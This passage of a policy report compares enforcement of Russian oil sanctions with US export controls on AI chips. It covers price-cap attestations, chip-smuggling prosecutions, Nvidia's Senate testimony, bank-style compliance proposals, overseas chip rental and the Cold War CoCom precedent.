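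On 19 and 20 September 2026, a large group of tankers carrying Russian oil passed through the English Channel. The Robert Lansing Institute's *Russian Flag as a Shield* (2026) interprets the passage as part of how Moscow is adapting to the seizures. A navy normally needs Russia's consent to board a Russian-flagged ship on the high seas, so the Russian flag protects the cargo better than a false one did. Wired-Gov's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?* treats the switch to the Russian flag as a sign that boardings worked and an obstacle to more of them.

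The change does make enforcement easier in one respect. A tanker's Russian flag shows which country stands behind it, so a port or bank can't plausibly claim to have missed the connection. European governments could still hold the remaining open registries to their duty to supervise their ships, as *Stiffening European Sanctions Against the Russian Oil Trade* (Brooks, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) argues. Brooks and Harris estimate that strict enforcement of that duty could cost Russia 14 percent of its revenue from Baltic ports.

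### The price cap on paper

The price cap on Russian oil depended more on paperwork than any of these measures did. Western shipowners and insurers rarely saw the sales contract for a cargo, so the rules let them rely on a signed statement from the trader that the price was within the cap. An insurer that collected the statement in good faith was generally safe from punishment, even if the statement was false.

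A trader could therefore satisfy the insurer just by writing a sentence. The trader might be a new company in a country that had not joined the cap, with no assets from which a Western government could collect a fine. The insurer had no strong reason to investigate, since asking more questions could only lose it business.

The invoice price is also only part of what a buyer pays. Official advisories warned that inflated charges for freight and other services could conceal a price above the cap. Investigators can detect this by comparing the charges with normal rates for the route. If freight usually costs $10 a barrel and the bill shows $20, someone should have to explain the difference. The coalition later required a new statement for each cargo and let service providers ask for an itemised list of costs. These changes gave investigators more information but did not require anyone to check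 it.

Market prices offered another test. When Russian crude was trading well above the $60 cap, a statement that a cargo had cost less deserved suspicion. In mid-2025 the market price fell below the cap, and tankers with Western owners or insurers could lawfully carry more Russian oil, as Brookings' *Stiffening European sanctions against the Russian oil trade* explains. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan responded by lowering the cap to $47.60 from September 2025, but the United States did not join them. The EU later lowered its cap to $44 and, in July 2026, froze it there for a year.

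Chip sellers rely on a similar document, a signed statement from the buyer about who will use the servers. The Singapore fraud case shows that such a statement can support a prosecution, but the price cap shows that it does little to stop the sale if the seller is allowed to accept it without checking.

### American chip prosecutions

The United States has brought at least five major sets of criminal charges over AI chips since August 2025. The sums in the table are not all comparable, because some refer to goods and one refers to payments.

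| Case | Sum | Charges | Dates and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Tens of millions of dollars of chips | Illegal exports | Two people charged in August 2025 |
| Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million of chips | Smuggling and illegal exports | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | $3.9 million in payments | Conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering | Indictment announced in November 2025 |
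| Supermicro employees and associates, New York | $2.5 billion of servers | Conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle, among others | First charges in March 2026; Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw not guilty; Chang is at large; Shao added in December 2026 |
| Greg Lui, Los Angeles | More than $300 million of servers | Three counts, including conspiracy to violate export control law | Arrested on 1 October 2026 |

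These sums total about $3 billion, and the New York case accounts for roughly five-sixths of that. Even by the prosecutors' account, not all of those servers reached China.

Lui owns a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork and shipping through third countries. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, which would be a more important buyer than the brokers or small resellers in earlier cases. The charges remain unproven.

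On 8 December 2026, prosecutors in the New York case unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier version. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a defendant alongside Liaw and Chang. Prosecutors now allege that the group diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed is not a defendant, and the allegation doesn't settle who controlled the company. But the two largest suspected diversions may overlap, so estimates that add them together could count some servers twice.

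All five cases began after much of the alleged trade had happened. ALX's shipments allegedly ran for almost three years before the arrests. A tanker owner who loses a ship also loses its future voyages, but convicting a chip smuggler does not stop the chips already running in China. Prosecution can still deter others, though defendants outside American reach, such as Chang, have less to fear from it. Sun's plea has also given prosecutors a possible witness against people higher in the supply chain.

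*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases and contrasts the sums involved with the small budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which polices the trade. Because BIS has so few investigators, much of the checking falls to the companies that sell the hardware.

### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

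Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, mainly about Nvidia's own duties. He acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that, as far as he knew, the company had never supplied controlled hardware to a buyer that "it believed was diverting" chips there or would do so.

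That wording concerns what Nvidia believed at the time. It leaves open whether Nvidia should have known more, and it doesn't cover chips that reached a smuggler after Nvidia sold them to a server maker. Huang reportedly said he probably learned around 2025 that some chips might be going to China. By then *The Wall Street Journal* had found dozens of Chinese distributors selling them.

Senator Mike Rounds asked Jensen Huang why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports his answer that the decision followed inspections at which Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Huang also told Senator Elizabeth Warren that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. The two answers are compatible, since a careful seller may stop supplying a customer it can't check without concluding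 that the customer is diverting chips. But they make it harder to excuse the chips Megaspeed received after June 2025, because Nvidia already had a reason to warn its other customers.

Nvidia has appointed a compliance chief, created the post of vice president of global intelligence, and set up a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. The chief security officer will report directly to Huang. These changes put compliance closer to the top of the company, where a sales manager can't easily overrule it. But they alone don't let Nvidia see who its customers' customers are. According to Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, US officials had reportedly identified gaps in Nvidia's checks on buyers in October.

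Huang conceded in his statement that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Tim Scott, the committee's chair, asked whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Both remarks raise the question of how much enforcement a government can leave to the seller.

### Regulating chip sellers like banks

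One proposal is to regulate chip sellers the way governments regulate banks. A bank in the United States must identify its customers and often those customers' owners, watch for unusual transactions, report suspicious ones to the Treasury, and have independent reviewers test its controls. Banks took these duties more seriously after large fines. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012. In 2014 BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving money for sanctioned Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients and paid almost $9 billion, more than its profit for the previous year.

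Fear of such penalties probably also explains why some banks began rejecting papers that named Malaysia as the origin of crude.

Chip sellers have not faced fines on that scale. BIS's best-known large penalty is the $300 million that Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was $57 billion, or about $626 million a day, so a $300 million fine would have equaled about half a day's sales. But BIS can already impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction, so illegal exports worth $2.5 billion could in principle lead to a $5 billion fine.

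A bank-style duty would also require a seller to look beyond its direct customers, just as a bank has to check who owns a company that opens an account. Nvidia would have to ask server makers where the machines were going and report a customer that kept inspectors away from some of its servers.

*From Reaction to Strategy*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests a related system in which officials would certify trusted sellers in advance instead of blacklisting bad ones after the fact. Only approved logistics firms could carry the goods, which would travel with digital waybills that are harder to forge than paper ones. Those firms would have to tell BIS if a shipment did not arrive within a set time. A new front company would start with no access, whereas under a blacklist it can buy until someone notices it.

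Critics reply that private firms make poor enforcers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees the Megaspeed affair as a "massive compliance failure" at Nvidia and a warning about outsourcing export controls. A company earns money on the sales it is supposed to question. It also can't demand bank records, read intelligence reports or interview a buyer under oath. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres.

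Experience with banking regulation also supports the critics. Banks over-report to protect themselves, and the Treasury received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2023, far more than investigators could read closely. Large fines don't guarantee good controls either. TD Bank paid about $3 billion in 2024 for failing to stop money laundering, more than a decade after the HSBC case.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because government examiners supervise banks. They read banks' files, some of them from offices inside the largest banks, and regulators can restrict a bank's business. A chip rule that copied the fines without the examiners would leave out an important part of the model. Finding enough examiners should be easier for chips, because there are fewer companies to examine. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, while a few chip designers and perhaps a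 few dozen server makers and large distributors handle most of the controlled hardware. Small resellers would still need watching.

### Oil wells and chip factories

The number of suppliers is the biggest practical difference between the two trades. Russia, Iran and Venezuela own their oil, so foreign governments can't stop production and have to target the ships, insurers, banks and buyers. Only a small group of companies designs chips that can train leading AI models, and most of them depend on TSMC for manufacturing. Officials can therefore set conditions before a chip is made, including conditions on the software it carries and the records its maker keeps.

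Timing matters more for chips than for oil. A refinery uses a barrel of oil once, so the seller soon has to find a ship and a buyer for the next cargo. Each cargo gives enforcers another chance, and even if they act late, a few months of disruption costs the seller income it can't recover. A smuggled chip has to cross the border only once and may then work for five years, so late enforcement may not affect the buyer at all.

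CSIS calculates that 609 leading Nvidia chips fit in a single freight box. At the $40,000 per chip it quotes, they would be worth about $24 million. CSIS found far less evidence of smuggling for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine fills 13 truck-sized containers and needs regular service from its only maker, the Dutch company ASML, which sold 53 of them in 2023.

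Technical support gives a chip supplier some influence after delivery, much as insurance does with tankers. Nvidia can refuse repairs, replacement parts and technical help to anyone whose serial numbers don't match its sales records. This influence is weaker than it is for lithography machines, because independent engineers can repair many servers and a chip may run for years without help.

### From buying chips to renting them

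Chinese companies also responded to the controls by renting chips abroad, which until November 2026 mostly avoided the rules without breaking them. At the Senate hearing, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

Renting suits a customer who can't safely buy. A smuggled chip at one and a half times a $25,000 price costs $37,500 and comes without a warranty. At an illustrative rent of $2.50 an hour, a chip in constant use costs about $21,900 a year, so renting is cheaper for about the first 20 months, even before counting the buyer's power and building costs. The rental operator also handles repairs.

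Inspections and location checks can't reveal such an arrangement, because the chips are at the location listed in their papers. Like the tankers' move to the Russian flag, this change removes the irregularity investigators had learned to look for.

Renting still leaves the enforcer in a better position than smuggling. The operator has records of contracts, payments and use, and it can end the service within minutes, whereas nobody outside China can switch off a smuggled chip in Shenzhen. Rented chips are therefore the part of Chinese firms' supply of computing power that officials can adjust at any time.

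An operator may depend on the customer it should refuse, as Megaspeed apparently did on Alibaba. The November rule therefore gives the decision to BIS, which can refuse the licence before the operator commits itself.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

People disagree about how far higher costs reduce or delay China's supply of chips, which is what the controls are for.

Enforcement that only raises the price of chips, without stopping any shipments, still reduces how many a buyer can get. A Chinese company with $1 billion to spend could buy 40,000 chips at $25,000 each, about 26,700 at one and a half times that price, or 20,000 at double. A richer buyer can raise its budget, but it then has less to spend on engineers, electricity or Chinese chips. Delay is worth more in a fast-growing field. If world AI computing capacity continues to grow about 3.3-fold a year, a country that is two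 years behind has about one-eleventh of what it would otherwise have.

CSIS is less hopeful. It thinks the chip controls can at best raise China's costs in the short run, and that it matters more whether China learns to make advanced chips at scale. On that view, BIS should assign its limited staff to controlling the machines, spare parts and design software that chipmaking requires. Congress is moving partly in that direction. The MATCH Act, one of the bills that McGuire expects to pass by the end of the year, would ban exports to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, the most advanced chipmaking tools the country can still buy. Limiting China's access to chips can also conflict with limiting its ability to make them, because scarce foreign chips give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei.

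From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through an informal body called the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, uses that history to warn that controls tend to spread to more goods, that technology leaks, and that allies fall out over enforcement.

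The best-known leak came to light in 1987. American analysts found that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers, and investigators traced the propellers to milling machines from Toshiba in Japan and Kongsberg in Norway. Both countries belonged to CoCom.

Even so, CoCom may have delayed Soviet progress. A Pentagon official who ran the American controls estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to a lead of two to five years in electronics. He was judging his own programme, and the CIA found soon afterwards that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The economist Philip Hanson concluded more cautiously that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint.

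According to the study, much of the Soviet lag came from an economy that couldn't make good use of the technology it obtained. Chinese companies are far better at this. After Huawei lost access to American chips and software, it built replacements, including its own operating system. The current controls have also expanded, as CoCom's did, from chips in 2022 to rented computing power in 2026. Each extension needs help from governments that lose business by giving it.

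The comparison with CoCom is weaker on quantity. The Soviet navy needed only a few milling machines to make better propellers, and Soviet engineers could learn from the design of a single imported computer. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips or more working together, and a company that studies one chip still lacks the factory to make the rest. A small leak that would have defeated CoCom's purpose may therefore leave the chip controls largely intact. Large orders pass through few enough sellers for officials to examine each one.
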